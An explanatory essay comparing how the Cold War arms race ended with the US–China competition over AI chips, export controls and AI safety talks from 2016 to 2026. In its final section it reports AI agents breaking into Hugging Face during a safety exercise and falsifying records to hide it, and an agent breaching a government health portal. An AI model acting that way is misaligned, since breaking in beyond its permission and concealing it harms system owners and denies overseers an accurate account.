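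The new American administration was slow to respond. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush, said on television that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the West. Bush spent months reviewing policy. Later in 1989, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks, although earlier Soviet leaders had used force in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Giving up Poland and East Germany was hard to reconcile with an aggressive plan.

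That September the Soviet Union also stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on long-range weapons. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and halved the Soviet force of heavy missiles, which carried ten warheads each and most threatened American silos. Igor Belousov, who ran the Soviet military-industrial commission, had told colleagues that "we need START like we need bread and water", and that he could accept having half as many weapons as the Americans.

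The table sets these moves beside the state of the Soviet economy, using figures from Brooks and Wohlforth.

| | Growth of output | Budget deficit, share of output | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1986** | 4.1% | 2.4% | Reykjavik |
| **1987** | 1.3% | 6.2% | INF Treaty |
| **1988** | 2.1% | 8.8% | Unilateral troop cuts |
| **1989** | 1.5% | 11% | Communist governments fall in Eastern Europe |
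| **1990** | −12% | 14% | Treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe |
| **1991** | −13% | 20% | START |

### Decline or new ideas

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the cost of continuing the Cold War explains most of the change in Soviet policy. They looked at the "old thinkers", the officers, party officials and KGB men who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. If ideas had driven the change, the old thinkers should have seen the country's position differently and offered another strategy, but few did. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, yet he later said that the Soviet Union "simply lacked the power" to oppose the NATO countries. Akhromeev, who killed himself when the coup collapsed, had written that the economic means for confrontation had run out. Baklanov argued that the country could bear the burden, but he convinced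 hardly anyone. Brooks and Wohlforth add that Gorbachev turned radical only around 1988, after his first economic programme had failed.

In *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), the political scientist Robert English traced Gorbachev's foreign policy to an intellectual revolution among liberal academics and officials. These "new thinkers" believed that the Soviet Union could not be safe while its rivals felt threatened, and many wanted it to join the West. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), English accused Brooks and Wohlforth of favouring material causes and leaving out this group's influence. He accepted that Soviet decline was necessary for the reforms but denied that it was sufficient. He argued that old thinkers went along with the reforms partly to protect their careers and partly because Gorbachev outmanoeuvred them, and that they later had reason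 to hide what they would have preferred.

English also offered an alternative. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the general staff, recalled that he and his superior had wanted to drop costly allies in poorer countries, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching every American weapon. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, replied that this was retrenchment too. Gareev's list even included a smaller army and fewer troops in Eastern Europe. He also wanted a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the hydrogen bomb effort, which Brooks and Wohlforth thought the economy could not have supported. They claimed only that retrenchment was the most likely response to decline, and conceded that their first article had implied too much about where the new ideas came from.

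Much of this argument depends on what counts as retrenchment. Gareev wanted to save money so that the Soviet Union could compete for longer, whereas Gorbachev ended up abandoning the competition. The evidence of decline makes it likely that any Soviet leader would have cut costs in the late 1980s, but it doesn't explain why Gorbachev stopped competing. Brooks and Wohlforth allow that ideas may explain narrower decisions, but in an arms race, decisions to admit inspectors or accept unequal cuts are major ones.

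The timing only partly fits the view that economic pressure drove Gorbachev's moves. The INF Treaty came in 1987, when the economy was stagnating, well before it collapsed. The later moves do fit a worsening crisis, but Gorbachev had helped to cause it. By Brooks and Wohlforth's own account, his attempt to speed up growth produced the deficits, the inflation and much of the debt. Some of the pressure on him after 1988 therefore resulted from his own earlier choices.

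In *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse* (2012), Campbell Craig objects that neither realists nor liberals can explain the Soviet collapse without nuclear weapons. The weapons certainly made retreat less frightening, since nobody was going to invade a country with thousands of warheads. But Brezhnev had the same protection and did not retreat.

Another explanation is that Reagan's hard line ended the arms race. Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces*, calls this part of a conservative mythology. The American build-up did make the arms race more expensive to continue, as Gorbachev's remarks before Reykjavik show. But he immediately responded by planning for higher military spending, and he dropped his demand for limits on SDI without getting any.

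### The scientists

Velikhov, the physicist who helped open the Kazakhstan test site, had been meeting American colleagues for years. In 1983 he discussed a ban on weapons in space with the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote to Andropov about it, as Velikhov recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*. In June 1984 Velikhov argued in a Washington Post article that space weapons would not work. His American friends did not yet know that he was one of Gorbachev's advisers, according to Physics Today (2013).

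Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that such contacts shaped Soviet policy from Khrushchev's time onwards. He set out to test this on missile defence, conventional forces and nuclear testing, but told an interviewer in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than he had hoped (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). Much of the other evidence comes from the scientists themselves, who naturally remember their advice as important.

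Andropov's government received much the same advice as Gorbachev's and did far less with it. The scientists had worked out how to monitor a test ban and why the Soviet Union need not fear SDI, so Gorbachev had answers ready when he wanted them. In such a centralised state, a handful of people with access to the leader could change policy quickly, but they could do very little if he wasn't interested.

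### Another general secretary

The Politburo had other candidates for leader in 1985. Grigory Romanov supervised the defence industry, and Viktor Grishin, who was 70, ran the party in Moscow. Judging by Andropov's and Chernenko's actions, either would probably have capped military spending, avoided new commitments abroad and sought some agreement with Washington. Gromyko's suggestion of February 1987 makes a deal on medium-range missiles quite plausible. It is much harder to imagine Romanov giving up two missiles for each American one, or standing by while East Germany disappeared. English (2022), in *Disparaging Gorbachev, Distorting Perestroika*, is certain that any other leader would have shed far more blood as the Soviet Union broke up.

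Such a leader might have held on for a long time. North Korea has kept arming through far worse poverty. But it doesn't try to match the United States, and Brooks and Wohlforth argue that a challenger with one much richer rival feels decline sooner than other states do.

Soviet decline may also have put Gorbachev in office. After three leaders died in 28 months, the Politburo wanted somebody younger and more energetic. Harvard's Davis Center points out that he took office meaning to strengthen both the Soviet Union and its alliance. The Politburo did not know it was choosing a man who would give up the Soviet position in Europe. Gromyko, who proposed him for the post, later likened him to a "Martian".

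The Soviet Union was losing the arms race and would have been losing it under any leader. Its leaders expected the next round of competition to leave them worse off, so they had reason to make large concessions to end it, while the Americans could wait for better terms. Two powers that both expected to gain from competing would have much less reason to settle. The closest example in these years was SDI. Reagan expected it to make the United States lastingly safer, and he refused to confine it to the laboratory even when Gorbachev was offering to abolish nuclear weapons.

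## How the United States and China came to compete over AI, 2016 to 2026

The competition between the United States and China over AI had no single beginning. Each government adopted plans and restrictions for various reasons, and only some of these measures were responses to the other's actions.

### Plans before controls

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese technology companies, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The Obama administration published a national plan for AI research that October. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030.

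American fears of losing an AI race date from that plan, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In its 2021 report, the commission urged the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

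The first Trump administration had already restricted some of this technology, for reasons that went well beyond AI. In 2019 and 2020 it cut the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei off from American technology. It also persuaded the Dutch government to stop China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and come from only one company, ASML. In Senate committee testimony titled *AI and the American Dream*, former national security official Feith (2026) calls this the clearest success of export controls.

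China was already trying to make its own chips when the United States imposed its controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, points out that Beijing had launched a national chip investment fund and the Made in China 2025 industrial plan years earlier. Chinese leaders wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers, and the treatment of Huawei gave them a stronger reason to.

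### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration required licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it generally intended to refuse those licences. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips but now needed as large a lead as possible.

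Transformer, relying on Wired's reporting, traces the controls to a few officials who had worked together at a Washington think tank and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had previously studied threats to human survival at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission. ChatGPT came out the following month, so the controls came before most politicians had paid much attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

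Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers slower versions of its chips that fell just within the limits. U.S. officials tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet them. In December 2024, U.S. officials added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

China retaliated by restricting exports of materials. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and it banned their sale to the United States the day after the US export controls of December 2024. In May 2024 it started a third round of its chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds together. China's chip subsidies began before the US controls but grew afterwards.

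Just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It also tried to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres.

### DeepSeek, rare earths and Nvidia's chips

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American one at a much lower price. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, a type Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023.

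Some people thought DeepSeek's efficiency showed that the controls had failed. Others disagreed, noting that DeepSeek's founder had called the chip restrictions his company's main problem. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, because China would not have imposed similar rules on itself.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI. It also called for denying advanced chips to adversaries, but the administration was already wavering on that.

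In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. It imposed the requirement in response to Trump's new tariffs rather than to a decision about AI. Later that month the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China, but reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the reversal was part of a trade deal that restored supplies of rare-earth magnets.

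The two governments repeated the exchange that autumn. In September the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by a listed one. In October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Washington then shelved the rule, and China suspended its new controls. Feith complains that restricted Chinese companies could again buy through subsidiaries.

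In December 2025 Trump also approved sales to China of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. He still refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation.

These reversals are hard to explain by structure alone. Trump faced the same rival throughout, yet he blocked a chip in April, allowed it in July and allowed a better one, the H200, in December. China's hold on rare earths would have constrained any president. But China used it in response to Trump's tariffs, and no shortage of magnets forced him to allow sales of the H200.

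### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies found other ways to use the best chips. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it apparently left a gap that let their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department did not say that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026. Renting access to the chips remained legal, because American law covered their sale but not their remote use.

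On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule against this and formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. That is far too few chips to train a leading model. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on the chips' use.

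No new Chinese move explains the rule's timing. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which suggests Lutnick had lost the argument.

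Trump was also on his way to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. bdnews24.com's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. So a scandal, a quarrel between departments and a bargaining tactic probably all affected when the rule appeared, but they don't explain why officials of both parties had wanted a similar rule for years.

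### Why any leaders might have competed

Three administrations with very different politics restricted China's access to chips. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office and dropped the limits on remote access, but introduced his own 22 months later. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22. Trump largely kept Biden's policy on the most advanced chips, as the structural account predicts.

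China's behaviour supports the same view. Feith argues that its drive for self-reliance doesn't depend on American provocation, since it became dominant or self-sufficient in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, drones and high-speed trains without facing comparable export controls. This shows that China would have tried to make advanced chips anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard. Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could buy Nvidia's freely.

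The military reasons for competing would also outlast a change of leaders. According to Anthropic, Chinese strategists hope AI will let their armed forces catch up with and then overtake America's, and the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A government that got such a model first could use it to break into a rival's systems before the rival repaired them, a threat that any leader in Washington or Beijing would find hard to ignore.

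Taiwan makes the competition more dangerous because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips and Beijing claims the island as its own. A conflict there could cut off the American chip supply, and American chip controls reduce what China would lose from one. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

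This is good evidence that the two countries would be rivals and compete over AI under most plausible leaders, but weaker evidence that they must skip precautions to get ahead. The three administrations were also not independent tests, because they shared a Congress, many advisers, and voters who had turned against China.

### Keeping a lead

The best-known advocates of competing with China mostly argue for keeping a lead rather than racing without limit. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly and deny rivals the chips they need to keep up. Authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share the economic benefits, or face better-armed opponents.

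Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028. It rejects the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It warns that a close contest would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States were far ahead.

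Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends, but this doesn't invalidate the test results.

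Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to compete fiercely and then give up part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Feith, by contrast, proposes restraining only China. He wants Congress to tighten the controls on chips, equipment and remote access, and sees no conflict between those controls and light regulation at home.

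*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies several gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it. The United States would then have to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. American leaders would also have to care enough about safety to slow down, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration. In September 2026, Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while Amodei and others were calling for a slower pace.

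The last gap is a problem for Anthropic's plan too, since having a lead doesn't make a government take precautions. China also can't be sure that the United States would use a lead only to buy time for testing, especially when American advocates talk about changing other countries' systems of government.

It is also uncertain whether anyone could hold a two-year lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any advantage to last. Anthropic blames much of the spread on smuggling, foreign data centres and "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. If so, the United States could lengthen its lead by stopping these practices. Abiri's figures can't show whether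 a lead would last without them, because all three were going on during the period the figures cover.

### Who told the story of a race

Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the claim "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of these actors sincerely believe it, while others may be exaggerating.

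Much of the evidence concerns who used the story and what they wanted. Transformer's article, whose author worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a longer study, gives these examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official decided that this was a sales pitch.
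- In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.
- In 2024 opponents of a California bill that required safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI".
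- In its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules on training data.

As with the missile gap, the story's usefulness to companies doesn't show that it was false. Altman's claim is the most telling because it was about a specific Chinese programme, and no public evidence of that programme has appeared.

Lobbying also explains the campaigns against regulation fairly well, but it explains the chip controls less well. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead, and notes that supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws used this argument in Congress in 2025. The chip controls, however, cost Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, much of its Chinese business, and Nvidia fought them. If the industry had written the policy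 itself, Nvidia would probably have done better.

Anthropic thought the United States would win the competition over AI by keeping its chips from China, while Nvidia and Sacks thought it would win by selling chips everywhere, so that other countries would depend on American technology. Biden's officials followed the first view, partly because many of them expected AGI soon and believed that the first country to get it might keep a lasting advantage. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. People in the two administrations faced the same China but disagreed about the technology, so American policy depended partly on who held office.

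Transformer's article draws on the study Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for their account of the race story, so the three do not independently confirm one another. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded some of the research institutes that the article says influenced Biden's policy. The article criticises that influence, so the funding gives little reason to suspect bias towards it.

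### A story that could come true

Some critics worry more about what the story may cause than about whether it is accurate. In a 2024 essay on why an AI arms race isn't inevitable, the researcher Grace Werner argued that Chinese leaders may start the programme Americans already fear if they conclude that the United States is trying to reach superintelligence first and dominate them with it. Rendall and colleagues take up her argument. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, warned in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that aggressive American policy could lead to conflict and wreck efforts to agree on AI safety. Contributors to a Cambridge collection of essays make a similar point, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

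This is a version of the spiral model, and Transformer reported one small piece of evidence for it. When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said its opening line made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. China's larger chip fund also suggests that American measures influence Chinese spending.

Chinese leaders have reasons to worry besides American speeches about a race. American companies would be far ahead in computing power even if nobody in Washington spoke of a race, and the 2022 export controls hurt Chinese laboratories whatever their stated purpose. Changing the language without changing the policy would probably not reassure them much.

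### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's main policy documents are about using AI throughout the economy. Its AI+ Initiative, the most complete statement of its strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Officials at the main economic planning agency have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", which suggests wide application more than a decisive breakthrough.

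Chinese laboratories are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and described a path to superintelligence. But many leading Chinese scientists doubt that making language models ever larger will produce AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, thinks AGI will have to act in the physical world, as a robot does.

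American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese companies. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Zhipu is a small company and Alibaba announced plans in early 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on computing and AI. Even so, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

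Estimates of computing power show how far China depends on American chips. The estimates come from studies cited in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, by Feith, Anthropic and Singh. An H100 is the standard Nvidia chip of 2022.

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| **Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026, as a share of American output** | 1–2% |
| **Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's** | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
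| **Chips smuggled into China through 2025** | the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s; the middle estimate is about a third of China's computing power |
| **Share of China's computing power rented abroad** | about a quarter by the end of 2026, a third by the end of 2027 |

These figures make the Chinese documents harder to interpret. A government that can't get enough chips has good reason to emphasise using AI widely instead of building the largest models, even if it would like to do both. Its published plans also wouldn't reveal a secret programme. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the convention banning biological weapons while it was expanding its programme to make them.

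A large, secret state programme to build AGI would probably need to centralise computing power, though, and Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to do so. Chinese companies are still competing with each other for scarce hardware.

Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, yet by April 2026 China had received none. American licensing rules were one reason, but Feith thinks Chinese officials may also have resisted, in some cases to make laboratories buy from Huawei. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to turn away chips better than anything it could make in quantity. Feith also suggests that the Chinese may have been holding out for Blackwells, or may already have had better chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. That could explain why some companies could do without the H200, but it explains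 less well why a government short of computing power would discourage purchases.

Events in 2026 have given China more reason to change course. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories are beginning to withhold their best models from publication, although they may be doing this simply to make money. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The available evidence supports that judgement for the Chinese government, but less so for the leading companies, which say they want AGI and go to great lengths to get the chips.

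### Is this an arms race?

Whether the competition counts as an arms race depends on how much each side is responding to the other. The table shows what seems to have prompted the main government actions.

| Move | Main cause |
|---|---|
| **China's first chip fund, 2014** | Dependence on imported chips |
| **China's AI plan, 2017** | Economic aims, with AlphaGo and American research plans as a spur |
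| **American chip controls, 2022** | China's growing military and technical power, not a particular Chinese act |
| **China's limits on gallium and germanium, 2023** | American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chip technology |
| **China's third chip fund, 2024** | An older policy that the controls made more urgent |
| **China's rare-earth licences, April 2025** | American tariffs |
| **American approval of the H20, July 2025** | Lobbying by Nvidia and a trade deal over rare earths |
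| **China's wider rare-earth controls, October 2025** | The Affiliates Rule |
| **American rule on foreign data centres, November 2026** | Evasion of earlier controls and a scandal at Nvidia |

The two governments respond to each other most clearly with export restrictions, sometimes within days. This resembles a trade war more than a naval arms race, because each side is trying to deny the other something it needs. Such restrictions can still make both sides less secure and give each a reason to prepare for worse.

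AI development itself fits the definition poorly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete for customers, staff and investors, and they would almost certainly keep building larger models even if every Chinese laboratory closed. Britain, by contrast, would have had little reason to order eight dreadnoughts in 1909 without the German fleet. Chinese developers follow American models closely, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes them as racing in other directions, towards efficiency, wide use and robots.

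Military spending on AI looks more like an arms race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and officials and contractors justified the increase by citing China. Those sums are a tiny fraction of what companies spend, but the armed forces can adapt models that companies have already paid to develop. Generals and ministers in each country therefore have to watch the other's commercial laboratories as well as its weapons programmes.

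Rendall and colleagues add that AI lacks the secrecy and strict technology controls of the early nuclear competition. Chinese companies still publish many of their models, and in 2025 the American government was approving chip sales to China. The rule of November 2026 moved American policy closer to the nuclear pattern. If Beijing responds by gathering its scarce chips into a single state programme, the case for calling this an arms race will be much stronger.

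## American and Chinese talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

While the two governments were restricting each other's supplies of chips and minerals, their officials met to discuss the dangers of AI. By early December 2026 the governments had agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and to warn each other of serious AI accidents. The American Treasury Secretary reported an understanding about other military uses of AI. Neither government had agreed to limit how powerful its AI could become.

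### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, and officials began talks the following spring.

Those officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls their exchange "in-depth, professional, and constructive". However, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic question and soon turned to the American export controls imposed a year and a half earlier.

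Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered two explanations. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". He also thought they were less interested than Americans in AGI, so the risk of losing control of it seemed remote from the uses they had in mind. Better evidence of danger might persuade officials who think the risk is remote, but it would be less likely to persuade those who suspect a trap, since a rival setting one would also talk about danger. The Chinese had some grounds for suspicion, because the United States wanted to discuss the risks of AI while denying them the chips to build it. The Soviet government had objected to the Baruch plan partly because it would have preserved an American lead in nuclear weapons.

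Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, shortly after the Democrats lost the presidential election. The Los Angeles Times describes the result as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Fudan University describes it more narrowly, saying that the presidents affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the narrower wording, a government could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, as long as a person made that decision.

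Both sides gave up little in the Lima statement. Neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war, and a foreign government could hardly check who or what had decided on a launch. Sullivan valued the statement mainly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could agree on something about AI.

### The Trump administration's change of mind

Sullivan told Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested. Sullivan is a political opponent of Trump, but later events support his account. Fudan University notes that a second round of talks never reached the agenda in 2025.

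Reuters' *Xi pushes for global AI watchdog at APEC* (2025) reports that Xi promoted a global body to govern AI at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international organisations. At the earlier talks in Geneva, the Americans had wanted to discuss AI's risks, but the Chinese had changed the subject.

The American position shifted after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills, in April 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. Daniel Remler, who had taken part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

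Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw Anthropic's Mythos model as both an advantage over China and a reason for talks with it. In April he hailed the model as a step that would keep America ahead (Miami Herald, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*), and by mid-May he was in Beijing discussing guardrails. He saw no conflict between the two, saying that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to talk (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

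Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks with China had almost no support among American policymakers, who thought the winner of the AI race would take everything. The newspaper also described an older worry that China would plead weakness and win concessions. Washington now believes it gave too much away when China joined the World Trade Organization, and again in talks on hacking under Barack Obama.

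Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Fudan University points out that this turned the talks towards a shared enemy and away from the two governments' own conduct. Trump said only that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

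Foreign Minister Wang Yi's long official account of the summit, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), doesn't mention AI. In it, Wang calls for competition "within proper limits" and repeats Xi's question whether the two countries can overcome the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war. He calls this a question for Chinese and American leaders to answer together, so at least in public he treats the outcome as a matter of leaders' choices. Four days later, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, The Standard reported.

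### The Washington summit

Xi came to Washington in September. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Trump wrote on social media on the first day of the visit that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested that he still opposed new safeguards. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The results were more concrete than those remarks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes a White House fact sheet that announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. China's foreign ministry issued a one-page statement with the same two items, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum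 on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The dialogue and the channel are the best-documented results of the talks because both governments put them in writing. Their accounts did not fully match. The White House fact sheet said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Two days later, in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Guo still called the dialogue the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The name hardly matters, but the fact sheet evidently used "agreed" loosely.

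### What an incident channel would need

Over the summer, break-ins by AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own, had given both governments a reason to want the channel. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They then falsified records to try to hide the break-in, VOA reports. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither incident involved China, but an agent could also break into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident.

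Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would each first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably some technical staff to handle the reports. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

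Delay would be a problem. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, dates it to 11 to 13 July, but the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been Chinese, Beijing might have spent a week investigating an apparent American attack before anyone in Washington knew there was something to report.

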